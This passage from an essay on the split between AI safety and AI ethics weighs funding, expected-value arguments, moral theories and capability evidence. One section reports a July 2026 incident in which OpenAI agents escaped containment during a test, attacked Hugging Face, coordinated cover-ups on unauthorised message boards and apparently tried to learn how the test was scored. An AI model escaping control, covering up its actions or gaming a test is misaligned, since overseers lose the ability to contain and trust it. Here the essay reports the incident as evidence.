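At least one foundation supports both fields. The Packard Foundation is a founding member of Humanity AI, which funds work on the ethics side. Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records $450,000 in 2025 and 2026 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring leading scientists together to work on reducing AI risks. Packard filed the 2026 grant under "Just Societies, Democracy, Rights, and Governance", a heading that would suit most AI ethics organisations. The sum is small, and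 although it could in principle have gone to an AI ethics organisation, there is no indication that it was taken from one.

Coefficient has to choose between causes, but the choice is not usually between AI safety and AI ethics. Berger writes that his organisation still faces "some zero-sum budget decisions" between its funds, which also cover global health and farm animals. In *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, Reid (2026) puts Coefficient's commitments to global health charities that GiveWell recommends at $4.5 billion for 2026 to 2028. A dollar Coefficient does not spend on alignment is therefore more likely to go to malaria prevention than to Gebru's institute. That trade-off is easing for now because nearly all of Coefficient's funds have bigger budgets in 2026.

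Safety money could still weaken AI ethics by drawing away future researchers, even if no foundation moved funding from one field to the other. A doctoral student who would have studied biased hiring software might choose safety instead because it has more jobs and better pay. Grant records would not show that loss. This is probably the most plausible form of the complaint about money, and testing it would require career data.

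### Next to the industry

Both fields are tiny compared with the industry they study. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to the Financial Times, much of it on data centres for AI. Funding for safety from philanthropy and the British institute came to perhaps $600 million, or $1 for every $700. Humanity AI's $100 million a year is about $1 for every $4,000. These ratios are only a rough guide to spending on capability, because the data centres also run ordinary cloud services and some safety research, and the $410 billion excludes researchers' pay and every other AI company. But moving all the safety money to AI ethics would hardly change the balance of funding between critics and builders.

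But the industry's wealth may soon change the balance between the two fields. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion when the company went public. That is 224 times the Humanity AI pledge. Nobody knows how much will go to AI safety, and the charities preparing for the money include several that work on poverty and animal welfare. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and the price could fall before then.

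This money could also make safety groups less independent. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) connects the next wave of donations with Redwood Research, a nonprofit that Coefficient funds. Redwood's chief scientist helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. If such groups come to rely on gifts of AI shares, a finding that leads to a long pause in development could shrink their own funding. Moskovitz and Tuna have moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit so that they won't personally profit from it, but how much the nonprofit can give away still depends on Anthropic's share price.

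## How should present harms be weighed against an uncertain catastrophe?

The standard argument for giving AI safety so much money is based on how many lives an effort would save "in expectation", meaning on average over all the ways things might turn out. This is the number of people a catastrophe would kill, multiplied by the probability of the catastrophe and by the share of that probability the effort would remove. As Greaves argues in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the possible disasters are so large that even a tiny cut in their probability could score very highly.

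Suppose AI has a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people, and some effort cuts that chance by one part in a thousand, to 0.999%. That saves 80,000 lives in expectation. If the chance is one in a million, the same proportional cut saves eight. The last column below is calculated for an effort that costs $100 million.

| Chance of catastrophe | Lives saved by cutting it one part in a thousand | Cost per life |
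|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2,000,000 | $50 |
| 3% | 240,000 | $417 |
| 1% | 80,000 | $1,250 |
| 0.38% | 30,400 | $3,289 |
| 0.1% | 8,000 | $12,500 |
| One in a million | 8 | $12.5 million |

*In defence of fanaticism* cites an estimate that malaria nets prevent the death of one young child for about every $3,710 spent. At 0.38%, a real forecast discussed below, the imaginary safety project saves lives at about the same cost as the nets. At one in a million, it costs over 3,000 times as much per life.

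The size of the risk reduction matters as much as the probability, though people argue about it far less. If the project lowers the risk by one part in a million instead of one in a thousand, every number of lives in the table shrinks a thousandfold, and at a 1% risk each life costs $1.25 million. Nobody can measure how much a safety project lowers the chance of extinction, and it could even raise it. If Gebru is right that donors worried about AI helped start the race to build it, some of their money increased the risk.

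### The case without future generations

None of these figures includes future people, whom longtermists do count. Bostrom (2013) argues in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* that, on many theories of value, even fairly small reductions in existential risk have enormous expected value, because extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing.

Critics who reject longtermism sometimes assume that the case for AI safety falls with it. It doesn't, if the catastrophe would come within the lives of people now living. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, make the case with the ordinary cost-benefit analysis that American agencies use for road safety. They consider a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years, and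 they assume that it would lower the risk of a catastrophe with at least five billion deaths by 0.1 percentage points. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. The world has fewer than nine billion people, so each American's risk of death falls by at least 5/9 of 0.1 points, or about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million per life, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
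4. Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, this comes to $646 billion.
5. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, and their share is worth $517 billion, which is still more than the cost.

The result depends mostly on the assumed 0.1-point reduction in risk, which is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a huge number of worlds like ours and claiming that the package would avert a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. Most of the money is for pandemics, and at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance, so readers can infer little about AI alone from the total.

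Their method can test that part separately. Counting only living Americans, spending $10 billion on AI pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe by about 1 in 50,000. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% existential risk from AI over a century, or roughly 1% per decade. At that level, the money has to cut the risk by about one five-hundredth, which seems achievable. But if the risk over the decade is one in a million, removing it completely would be worth only about $500 million, and most of the $10 billion would be wasted.

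Shulman and Thornley also think the longtermist argument would require policies that voters in a democracy would never accept. If the loss of future generations outweighs everything else, a government should cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for tiny reductions in risk, and build underground colonies whose residents train to restart civilisation.

Riley Harris's *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad explains that the longtermist case for reducing existential risk is weaker when the risk is higher. Suppose that every century carries the same risk *r* of extinction, and that the coming century is worth *v*, the next 2*v*, the one after 3*v*, and so on. Cutting the coming century's risk by a fraction *f* is then worth *fv*/*r*. If *r* is 20%, removing the coming century's risk entirely is worth only five times *v*, because humanity will probably go extinct soon afterwards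 anyway. If *r* is 0.1%, it is worth a thousand times *v*. A pessimist can avoid this result if the danger is temporary, but would have to argue for that separately. The case based on saving people now alive doesn't have this problem, because a higher risk means there are more of them to save.

### Does anyone know the probability?

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) objects to the first number in the table. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can estimate the chance of a huge asteroid strike from thousands of small ones and some physics. Extinction by AI has no comparable past cases and no reliable theory, so forecasters have to guess, and their guesses vary widely. In a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the middle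 half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median among "superforecasters", people trained in forecasting, was 0.38%.

A forecaster's record on other questions can't settle who is right about the risk of catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability of an event and another who also knows it but never gives a probability below 1%. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first was better. Someone who greatly exaggerates rare dangers can therefore have an excellent record.

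Surveying more people doesn't obviously make the estimates more reliable. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median probability of 5% for something like human extinction, and that several wordings of the question got similar answers. This makes it less likely that the 5% was an accident of phrasing, but the answers are still guesses, however many people give them. Narayanan and Kapoor also note that critics have faulted the survey for non-response bias, which arises when the people who answer differ from those who don't.

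Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, agrees that a single probability is the wrong tool but draws a different lesson. He imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. The probability of rolling a star is at least 1/6, because one side has a star, and at most 4/6, because two sides are blank. Lohn calls the lower number Belief and the higher one Plausibility, and the gap between them represents ignorance.

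An expert who puts the chance of extinction at 25% might have solid evidence for that figure, or she might have almost no evidence either way, with a Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 99.7%. If we treat those last two figures as limits on the probability, which Lohn warns is not always appropriate, the project in the table saves between 8,000 and 8 million lives. That range is more honest than a single number, but a finance minister couldn't use it to decide how much to spend.

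Governments must decide how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe even if they refuse to estimate its probability, and spending nothing implicitly assumes that the risk is too small to justify the expense. Narayanan and Kapoor sensibly recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, but they also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. That is a forecast about the same unprecedented event, so their doubts about forecasting apply to it too.

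Smaller disasters are easier to reason about because they resemble past events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 on the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62%, and the median superforecaster at 70%. Those forecasts could justify a fair amount of safety work even if the odds of extinction remain unsettled.

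### Tiny chances of enormous stakes

Even someone who accepts the probability estimates may doubt that we should choose by multiplying them by the value of each outcome. In a case Wilkinson calls Dyson's Wager, a donor has $2,000. She can pay for malaria nets, which in this simplified case are certain to save one life. Or she can fund research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research will almost certainly fail, but it has a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. However small that chance is, the research has the higher expected value.

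Fanaticism is philosophers' name for the principle that, for any sure benefit and any probability above zero, some prize is big enough to make the gamble better. Most people find this absurd. Richards and colleagues accuse those who make AI extinction a global priority of reasoning this way, and compare it to Pascal's wager, in which even a slight chance of hell outweighs everything on earth because the loss is infinite. They point out that a large asteroid could also wipe us out, yet governments spend little on deflecting one because an impact is so unlikely.

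Wilkinson defends fanaticism, mainly because he thinks rejecting it is worse. Suppose you would always accept a 1% smaller chance of winning in return for a vastly bigger prize. Each trade sounds reasonable, but after about 2,300 of them you have swapped a certain benefit for a one-in-ten-billion chance of an astronomically large one. To avoid this, you would have to refuse one of the trades, and it is hard to explain why that one was worse than the one before. A *Summary* of the philosopher Christian Tarsney's work on fanaticism describes a middle position, "permissivism", in which some preferences are incomplete, so neither the fanatic nor the sceptic is necessarily irrational.

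The case for AI safety doesn't depend on the outcome of this argument if the risk of catastrophe is anywhere near 1%. Homeowners insure against fires that are less likely than that, and eight billion deaths would be a finite loss. The charge of fanaticism fits best when someone concedes that the probability is tiny but argues that the number of future lives at stake compensates for it.

But a donor's decision depends on the chance that her money changes the outcome, which is far smaller than the chance of catastrophe. In the 1% row of the table, the whole $100 million has a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing extinction. If each dollar contributes equally, a donor who gives $2,000 of it buys a one-in-five-billion chance. That saves 1.6 lives in expectation, while Wilkinson's nets would save one life for certain, so she does face something like Dyson's Wager. A government choosing a whole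 programme faces more ordinary odds. Shulman and Thornley give their package at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing the outcome.

### What do we owe to particular people?

Comparing total benefits ignores how they are distributed. Contractualists, who hold that an action must be justifiable to each person it affects, compare individual claims instead of adding them up. *If Contractualism, Then AMF*, an essay on an effective altruist forum, explains that the strength of a claim depends largely on how much that person stands to gain in expectation. If the risk of catastrophe is 1%, the safety project lowers each person's chance of death by one in 100,000, whereas a man jailed because of a false face-recognition match stands to gain his freedom. Eight billion people have a claim on the safety project, but each claim is weak, and on this view they don't simply add up to a strong one.

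The objection is most damaging to longtermism. *Longtermism, aggregation, and catastrophic risk* (Curran 2022) argues that each future person has only a weak claim to our help in preventing catastrophe. Curran (2025) concludes that the longtermist appeal to beneficence rests on an assumption about when we may add up benefits to different people. Someone who rejects that assumption can also reject the longtermist conclusion, however many future people it involves.

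For people now alive, the answer depends on how likely the catastrophe is and how much a policy would reduce that likelihood. If the risk is 25% and a treaty would halve it, each person's chance of being killed falls by 12.5 percentage points, which gives each of them a very strong moral claim to the treaty. Under a compromise view called partial aggregation, many fairly serious harms can together outweigh a graver one, but no number of trivial harms can. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, asks how this view should apply to risk. It is unclear whether a one-in-100,000 chance of death counts as a serious harm, because the outcome is death, or as a trivial one, because people accept such chances when they drive.

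Contractualism also supports AI ethics less reliably than it first appears to. An audit of hiring software that spares ten out of a million applicants an unfair rejection gives each applicant a one-in-100,000 chance of benefiting, and a job is worth less than a life. The theory favours helping the man in jail, an identified person, over most preventive work in either AI ethics or AI safety. The "AMF" in the essay's title is the Against Malaria Foundation, which is unrelated to AI.

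Giving priority to the worst off, as Bristow and colleagues say AI ethics does, has much the same effect. Prioritarians give a benefit more weight when it goes to someone badly off. Giving it ten times the weight would change many decisions, but Lohn cites a study in which sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1% and a more concerned group put it at 25%. That 250-fold disagreement could easily matter more than the tenfold weight. The worst off would also die in an extinction. Wilkinson notes that prioritarianism, combined with expected value, leads to the same fanatical verdict in Dyson's Wager as simple addition.

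A rule that nobody else gets anything until the worst off are helped would block the safety project. But it would also block nearly all public spending in rich countries, including most work on biased lending there, because the worst off are more likely to need clean water than a fairer credit score.

The last objection is about responsibility. If a company's software wrongly cuts off someone's benefits, the company owes that person a remedy, and it can't get out of the debt by showing that the money would save more lives in expectation elsewhere. I can't use my neighbour's repair bill to fund a charity, however good the charity is. This seems right to me as a matter of ordinary morality,

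 but the debt belongs to whoever did the harm. It binds the company, and it binds a government that uses faulty software on its own citizens. It doesn't tell a foundation that harmed nobody where to send its money.

The same principle also counts in favour of safety, because a company that exposes everyone to a serious risk of death without asking them is already wronging them. *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) lists insurance, law and direct government intervention among society's ways of dealing with risk. Liability law compensates victims and deters wrongdoers, but after an extinction there would be nobody to compensate or sue, so the only option is to prevent it.

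### Evaluating a risk and the politics of risk

Sætra and Danaher think the two fields often talk past each other because they mix up two subjects. One is how likely a particular risk is and how bad it would be. The other is the politics of risk, which covers who gains when a society discusses one danger instead of another, and who gets to decide.

Two quotations from the computer scientist Joanna Bryson show the difference between evaluating a risk and making a political charge. She called existential risk a "fantasy", an evaluation that evidence about AI could prove wrong. She also called the extinction statement of May 2023 "openly regulatory interference", a political charge whose truth doesn't depend on whether the risk is real. Much of the quarrel over Hinton and the pause letter was about such charges, and no probability estimate could have resolved that part of it.

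To evaluate these risks, Sætra and Danaher recommend the tools that companies use to manage risk. They sketch a matrix of likelihood and impact, placing runaway AI at low likelihood and very high impact, and bias at extremely high likelihood but lower overall impact. They stress that these placements are only illustrations. A chemical company, they point out, has to prevent spills this year and also prepare for the day its whole business model stops working, and a competent board would not use one as an excuse to neglect the other.

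The standard responses to a risk are to tolerate it, treat it, transfer it to someone else or terminate the activity that causes it. The pause letter asked for a temporary version of the last option. A critic of AI safety could accept that extinction is possible and still argue for tolerating the risk for now. The two sides would then have a definite disagreement about how to respond to it.

Sætra and Danaher acknowledge that some critics regard the matrix itself as political, because choosing which risks to include already favours some people's concerns. A matrix for society as a whole also averages out differences in harm between groups, which are the main concern of AI ethics. Biased policing, for example, may have a moderate impact on a country and a ruinous one on a particular neighbourhood. Sætra and Danaher doubt that critics such as Bender and Gebru would want to fill in such a matrix,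 but see a slim chance of cooperation on a few shared demands, such as audits of algorithms.

### Where should the next dollar go?

The most important problem isn't always the best place to spend the next dollar. The first grants in a field usually go to the best projects, so later grants tend to do less good. A funder who thinks extinction matters a thousand times more than biased lending might still spend her next dollar on reducing bias in lending, if every promising safety project already has enough money. Shulman and Thornley's rule for governments reflects this, because it recommends funding each measure against catastrophe whose benefits exceed its costs, rather than ranking whole problems.

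A simple model shows how this can lead to a divided budget. Suppose a funder has $100 million, and the good a field does grows with the square root of its funding, so four times the money does twice the good. Spending *x* million on ethics produces 2√*x* units of good. Spending the same amount on safety produces 4√*x* if AI can escape human control, and nothing if it can't.

- If she is certain that it can, she should give $80 million to safety and $20 million to ethics.
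- If she is certain that it can't, ethics should get everything.
- If she thinks the odds are even, safety produces 2√*x* on average, and she should split the money equally. This yields about 28 units, compared with 20 if she gives it all to either field.

A funder who cares only about the expected total good should split her money between ethics and safety only if returns diminish. If each dollar did as much good as the one before, she should give everything to whichever field came out slightly ahead, however uncertain she was. With diminishing returns, her uncertainty determines the size of the split, which can be very uneven. If safety did ten times as much good as ethics on average for the same money, it could get 99% of the budget. Someone who is unsure whether total good or the claims of individuals matter more has a further reason to support both.

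Funders don't know the shape of these curves. Shulman and Thornley roughly guess that an American government programme for AI safety and governance might cost up to $10 billion over a decade. Philanthropists are expected to spend $1.8 billion in 2026, and at that rate they alone would spend $10 billion in under six years.

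## How much of the split is a disagreement about what AI can do?

People's estimates of how likely AI is to escape human control depend partly on how capable they expect it to become, and many people suspect that this explains the whole divide. In their view, people in AI safety fear extinction because they think the technology is strong, while people in AI ethics dismiss that risk because they think it is weak, and enough evidence would bring the two groups together.

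Häggström breaks the case for existential risk into premises, which makes this idea easier to test:

- It is possible to build a machine vastly better than people at whatever it takes to seize control of the world.
- This could happen in the not-too-distant future.
- Unless its builders take great care, the machine may develop goals that clash with human welfare.

Only the first two items on the list are about capability. Sceptics reject different items, and some of the best-known scepticism in AI ethics isn't about any of them.

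### What the sceptics claim

Emily Bender is sceptical that AI systems understand language. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), she and the computational linguist Alexander Koller imagined two people on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and starts answering in place of one of the islanders. It can manage small talk. But when a bear attacks the other islander, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. "Stochastic Parrots" applied the argument to large language models.

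The octopus story combines a claim about meaning with a prediction about behaviour. No test score can prove that a machine understands what its words mean. But the octopus also fails at a practical task it hasn't met before, and researchers can check whether language models fail at unfamiliar tasks too.

In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and three co-authors argued that deployed AI products often don't work, and that critics and regulators tend to debate whether a system is fair before anyone has established that it does its job. Some products are built for impossible tasks, such as reading criminality from a face. Others are badly engineered, fail in real conditions, or never had the abilities their sellers advertised. These failures don't show what the best models will be able to do, since a hospital can buy a useless alarm system in the same year that another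 company's model wins a mathematics medal.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI is powerful. Their 2025 essay on AI as a normal technology argues that inventions spread only as fast as people and institutions can change. Electric motors did little for factories until owners redesigned the buildings and the work around them, which took decades. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they wrote in 2026 that AI will "only" matter as much as the industrial revolution. They dispute how soon a capable machine would have any real power, without taking a position on how well it might do on a test.

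### Longer tasks, harder mathematics and a break-in

The best-known measure of capability is the "time horizon". METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, defines it as the amount of human labour a model can replace with a 50% success rate. A model with a five-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person five hours. The model usually finishes them much faster, so a five-hour horizon doesn't mean it can work alone for five hours.

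Horizons have grown faster than even some safety researchers expected. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours and that her forecasts looked much too conservative. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new results in November. According to a second-hand account, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish doubles every 3.6 months.

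Progress in mathematics has been even stronger evidence against the sceptics. The philosopher Dan Williams recalls in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026) that in 2022 a group of superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved that score in July 2025. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's Claude model, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, and Williams reports that others have independently verified it.

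The octopus story has held up poorly as a prediction about behaviour, because a model that writes a new proof can't have copied it from its training text. Bender and Koller could reply that their argument concerned systems trained on form alone, whereas developers now also train models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. That is a fair defence of the 2020 paper, but it also means we can no longer learn much from it about what the newest models can do.

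The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face gave evidence of what AI can do outside a benchmark. During a test, about 1,200 OpenAI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) got out of the company's control, and many of them joined an attack on Hugging Face's systems. David Futrelle writes in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (The Nation, September 2026) that the agents coordinated the attack, and attempts to cover it up, on message boards they had built without permission. He judged that they showed no superhuman intelligence but were well organised and very persistent. METR's investigators thought the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test would be scored.

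After the break-in, it would be hard to call these agents fancy autocomplete in any sense that makes them harmless. The incident also bears on Häggström's premise about goals, since nobody at OpenAI wanted it to happen. But finding out how a test is scored is very different from seeking control of the world. The break-in fits Raji's argument well, because one of the products that failed was OpenAI's own system for containing the agents.

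### How far can we trust the measurements?

The exact horizons are very uncertain. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Cotra gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, which is wide because METR's older test had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, though the models hadn't changed.

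The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data while allowing for errors in the estimates of how long the tasks take people. Because of such errors, the horizons could be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The doubling time could still be biased if the people METR timed on the harder tasks were more skilled.

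The main complaint of METR's critics is that a steady trend doesn't prove much if it measures the wrong thing. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar, that the main problem with generative AI has always been reliability, and that the graph covers only software. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that the tasks are artificial and quite unlike an office worker's day. A computer has to be able to score them, they don't involve working with other agents, and few carry a penalty for mistakes.

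METR tried to answer this objection in November by adding tasks that need judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers to use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. However, METR had rated the models' test designs "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, and it now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". There are too few tasks of this kind to tell how fast judgement is improving.

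Data from inside the companies support the same conclusion. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They handled 79% of the work of monitoring training runs but only 25% of writing code for running finished models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the investor and author Ramez Naam estimates that the longest tasks agents can complete 80% of the time are about 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the agents' favour, and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

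Part of that gap arises because METR's tasks use the pace of a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist who knows the project may be up to ten times as fast. Allowing for the full tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four. Naam's more important finding is that AI is improving more slowly at real work than on the benchmark. At 80% success, OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicted. If real work improved as fast as the benchmark, even the whole 33-fold gap would amount to only about five doublings, or a year and a half at 3.6 months each.

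The evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research is also mixed. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that its models were improving very roughly twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. OpenAI found only a small increase on a similar measure at its own company. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that rising spending and other inputs seem to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration.

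The record therefore refutes anyone who expected language models to stall at their 2021 or 2023 level. It doesn't refute Raji, because many ordinary products may still fail, and it partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between performance on a test and performance in a workplace. Williams, who is broadly sympathetic to their kind of scepticism, warns that the best sceptical arguments show only that change will be slower and smaller than the safety community expects, not that the community is wrong about its direction.

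### Who changed their minds?

Some people have changed their minds about what AI can do. In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman (2026) admits that he used to agree with critics who called AI "a con", a word Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna had used in the title of a book. He thought young researchers who worried about rogue AI were wasting their talent. He changed his mind after comparing old predictions with what happened. He cites the engineer Dan Luu, who checked 26 predictions by the technology critic Ed Zitron and found that 25 were wrong.

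Bregman's comparison is useful but selective. Zitron became known for attacking the industry's finances, and his bad forecasts about sales and bubbles don't discredit Raji's work on broken products. Bregman also claims that the world is running five months ahead of the scenario *AI 2027*, while Naam calculates that the same scenario overstated the length of real tasks AI can do by a factor of more than 100. They can reach opposite conclusions about the same month because Bregman is measuring research speed and Naam is measuring reliable work.

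Futrelle complains in an essay for The Nation that a surprisingly large number of left-wing critics dismissed the summer's hacks as marketing. He thinks people should worry even if they doubt that AI will take over, because criminals could direct a similar swarm of agents at essential services. His two main examples from AI ethics are Bender and Timnit Gebru. When someone asked Gebru to debunk a popular account of the Hugging Face attack, she replied that she hadn't spent decades on research to discuss "the Cookie Monster not being real".

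This suggests that the break-in didn't change Gebru's opinion of such warnings, but it doesn't tell us what she thinks of METR's findings, because she was asked about an account that Futrelle describes as overly anthropomorphised. The case against Bender is even weaker. Futrelle quotes her calling AI doomerism a form of hype, but she wrote that in 2023, and someone would have to ask her again to find out what she thinks three years later.

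Narayanan and Kapoor are a better test of how evidence can change a sceptic's views. In AI as Normal Technology they still call warnings of extinction sincere but wrong. Yet they think Dario Amodei's claim that a swarm of agents might take over the entire internet is "not obviously outside the realm of possibility", and they criticise cybersecurity researchers for not studying it. Five years earlier, before AI was part of the concern, Narayanan had warned his Princeton students that essentially the whole internet could go down for a long time. A person can evidently reject the core of the safety argument and still worry about a catastrophe.

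The same dispute arose outside AI ethics in 2026, between the psychologist Steven Pinker and the blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate, but Pinker declined and published his arguments in an open letter instead. He first objects to treating intelligence as a single quantity that runs from animals through humans to an all-knowing machine. He argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

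Alexander replied that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, even if the exact meaning of "intelligent" is unclear, just as a cruise ship is bigger than a person even though "big" can mean tall or wide. He cited a study in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI models' scores on any given benchmark, from grammar to software engineering. He also accused Pinker of repeatedly doubting, with each of a series of models since 2019, that AI would get much better. In 2023, for instance, Pinker doubted that it would "improve exponentially".

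Alexander has the better argument about the word "intelligence", and he rightly says that nobody has given a good reason why progress should stop just short of human level. But his cruise ship example doesn't answer Pinker's point about experiments. A drug trial takes years however clever the person running it is, and the need for such experiments could slow down a superintelligence too. Neither man belongs to AI ethics, and Williams counts Pinker among the responsible sceptics who accept that AI is improving quickly. Disagreement about what AI can do therefore doesn't follow the line between the two camps.

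### Would agreement about capability end the split?

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts, a small sample, and found two clusters of opinion. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and the other saw it as an uncontrollable agent. While 78% of all the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the safety argument's claim that different goals lead to the same intermediate ones. The least concerned experts also tended to know the least about such ideas. Learning the arguments might make people worry, or worried people might just read more about them.

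The Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) brought together 11 people who were sceptical of existential risk from AI and 11 who were concerned about it to discuss the subject for weeks. The two groups nearly agreed about long-run capability. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant an 88% chance, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. Yet the sceptics initially put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at about 0.1% and the concerned group put it at about 25%, and the discussions did little to close the gap.

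A rough calculation shows that little of this difference comes from forecasts of capability. Dividing each group's median estimate of the chance of catastrophe by its median estimate of the chance that such powerful AI arrives gives the chance that the AI, once it arrives, causes a catastrophe. This is about 0.1% for the sceptics (0.1/0.90) and 28% for the concerned group (25/0.88). If the sceptics adopted the other group's forecast of capability, their estimate of the risk would hardly change. Dividing medians is imprecise, and agreement about 2100 can hide a big disagreement about 2030, which matters to anyone who thinks society needs time to adapt. Still, most of the difference lies in what people expect powerful AI to do and whether they think humans could stop it.

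None of these participants represented AI ethics, where capability probably matters even less. COMPAS is a simple scoring tool, but it could still keep the wrong person in jail. Some weak systems could even cause a catastrophe. In Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, complains that people often discuss extinction without quantified evidence. She also warns that using AI models in the operation of nuclear systems could lead to catastrophic failures because the models are so unreliable.

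Better technology can also worsen the harms that ethicists worry about. An accurate face-recognition system would remove the errors that Joy Buolamwini and Gebru found in *Gender Shades*, but it would also be a better tool for tracking people. Better technology wouldn't resolve ethicists' objections to power either. A writer whose books a company took without permission has the same complaint however capable the resulting model is, and probably a more urgent one if the model could take her job. Gebru's dispute with Google over who may criticise a company's products wouldn't have gone away if those products had been better.

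If everyone agreed that AI might soon be able to overpower its makers, critics could no longer dismiss the danger as imaginary, and the charge that AI companies are merely advertising would lose much of its force. The effect would be stronger if progress stopped tomorrow, because AI safety would lose most of its urgency while AI ethics could continue nearly all of its current work.

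## Are present harms and catastrophic risks one problem or two?

Two people who agree completely about what AI can do can still disagree about whether biased software and an uncontrollable machine are versions of the same problem. The answer affects practical questions, such as whether one regulator could handle both and whether what people learn from fixing one would help them fix the other.

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, argued that it is a mistake to see the two as disconnected. People who worry about the future should care about the research directions, policies and collaborations chosen now, because these could greatly affect what happens later. They also think people who work on privacy or bias could use the other side's forecasts and contingency planning. These are good reasons for the two groups to read each other's work, but they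 don't make the problems the same.

Part of the confusion comes from the old labels. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that "near-term" and "long-term" mix up four choices about what to study:

- capabilities: current AI systems or much more advanced ones
- impacts: immediate effects on society or effects far into the future
- certainty: problems that researchers understand fairly well or more speculative ones
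- extremity: harm on any scale or mainly the largest harms

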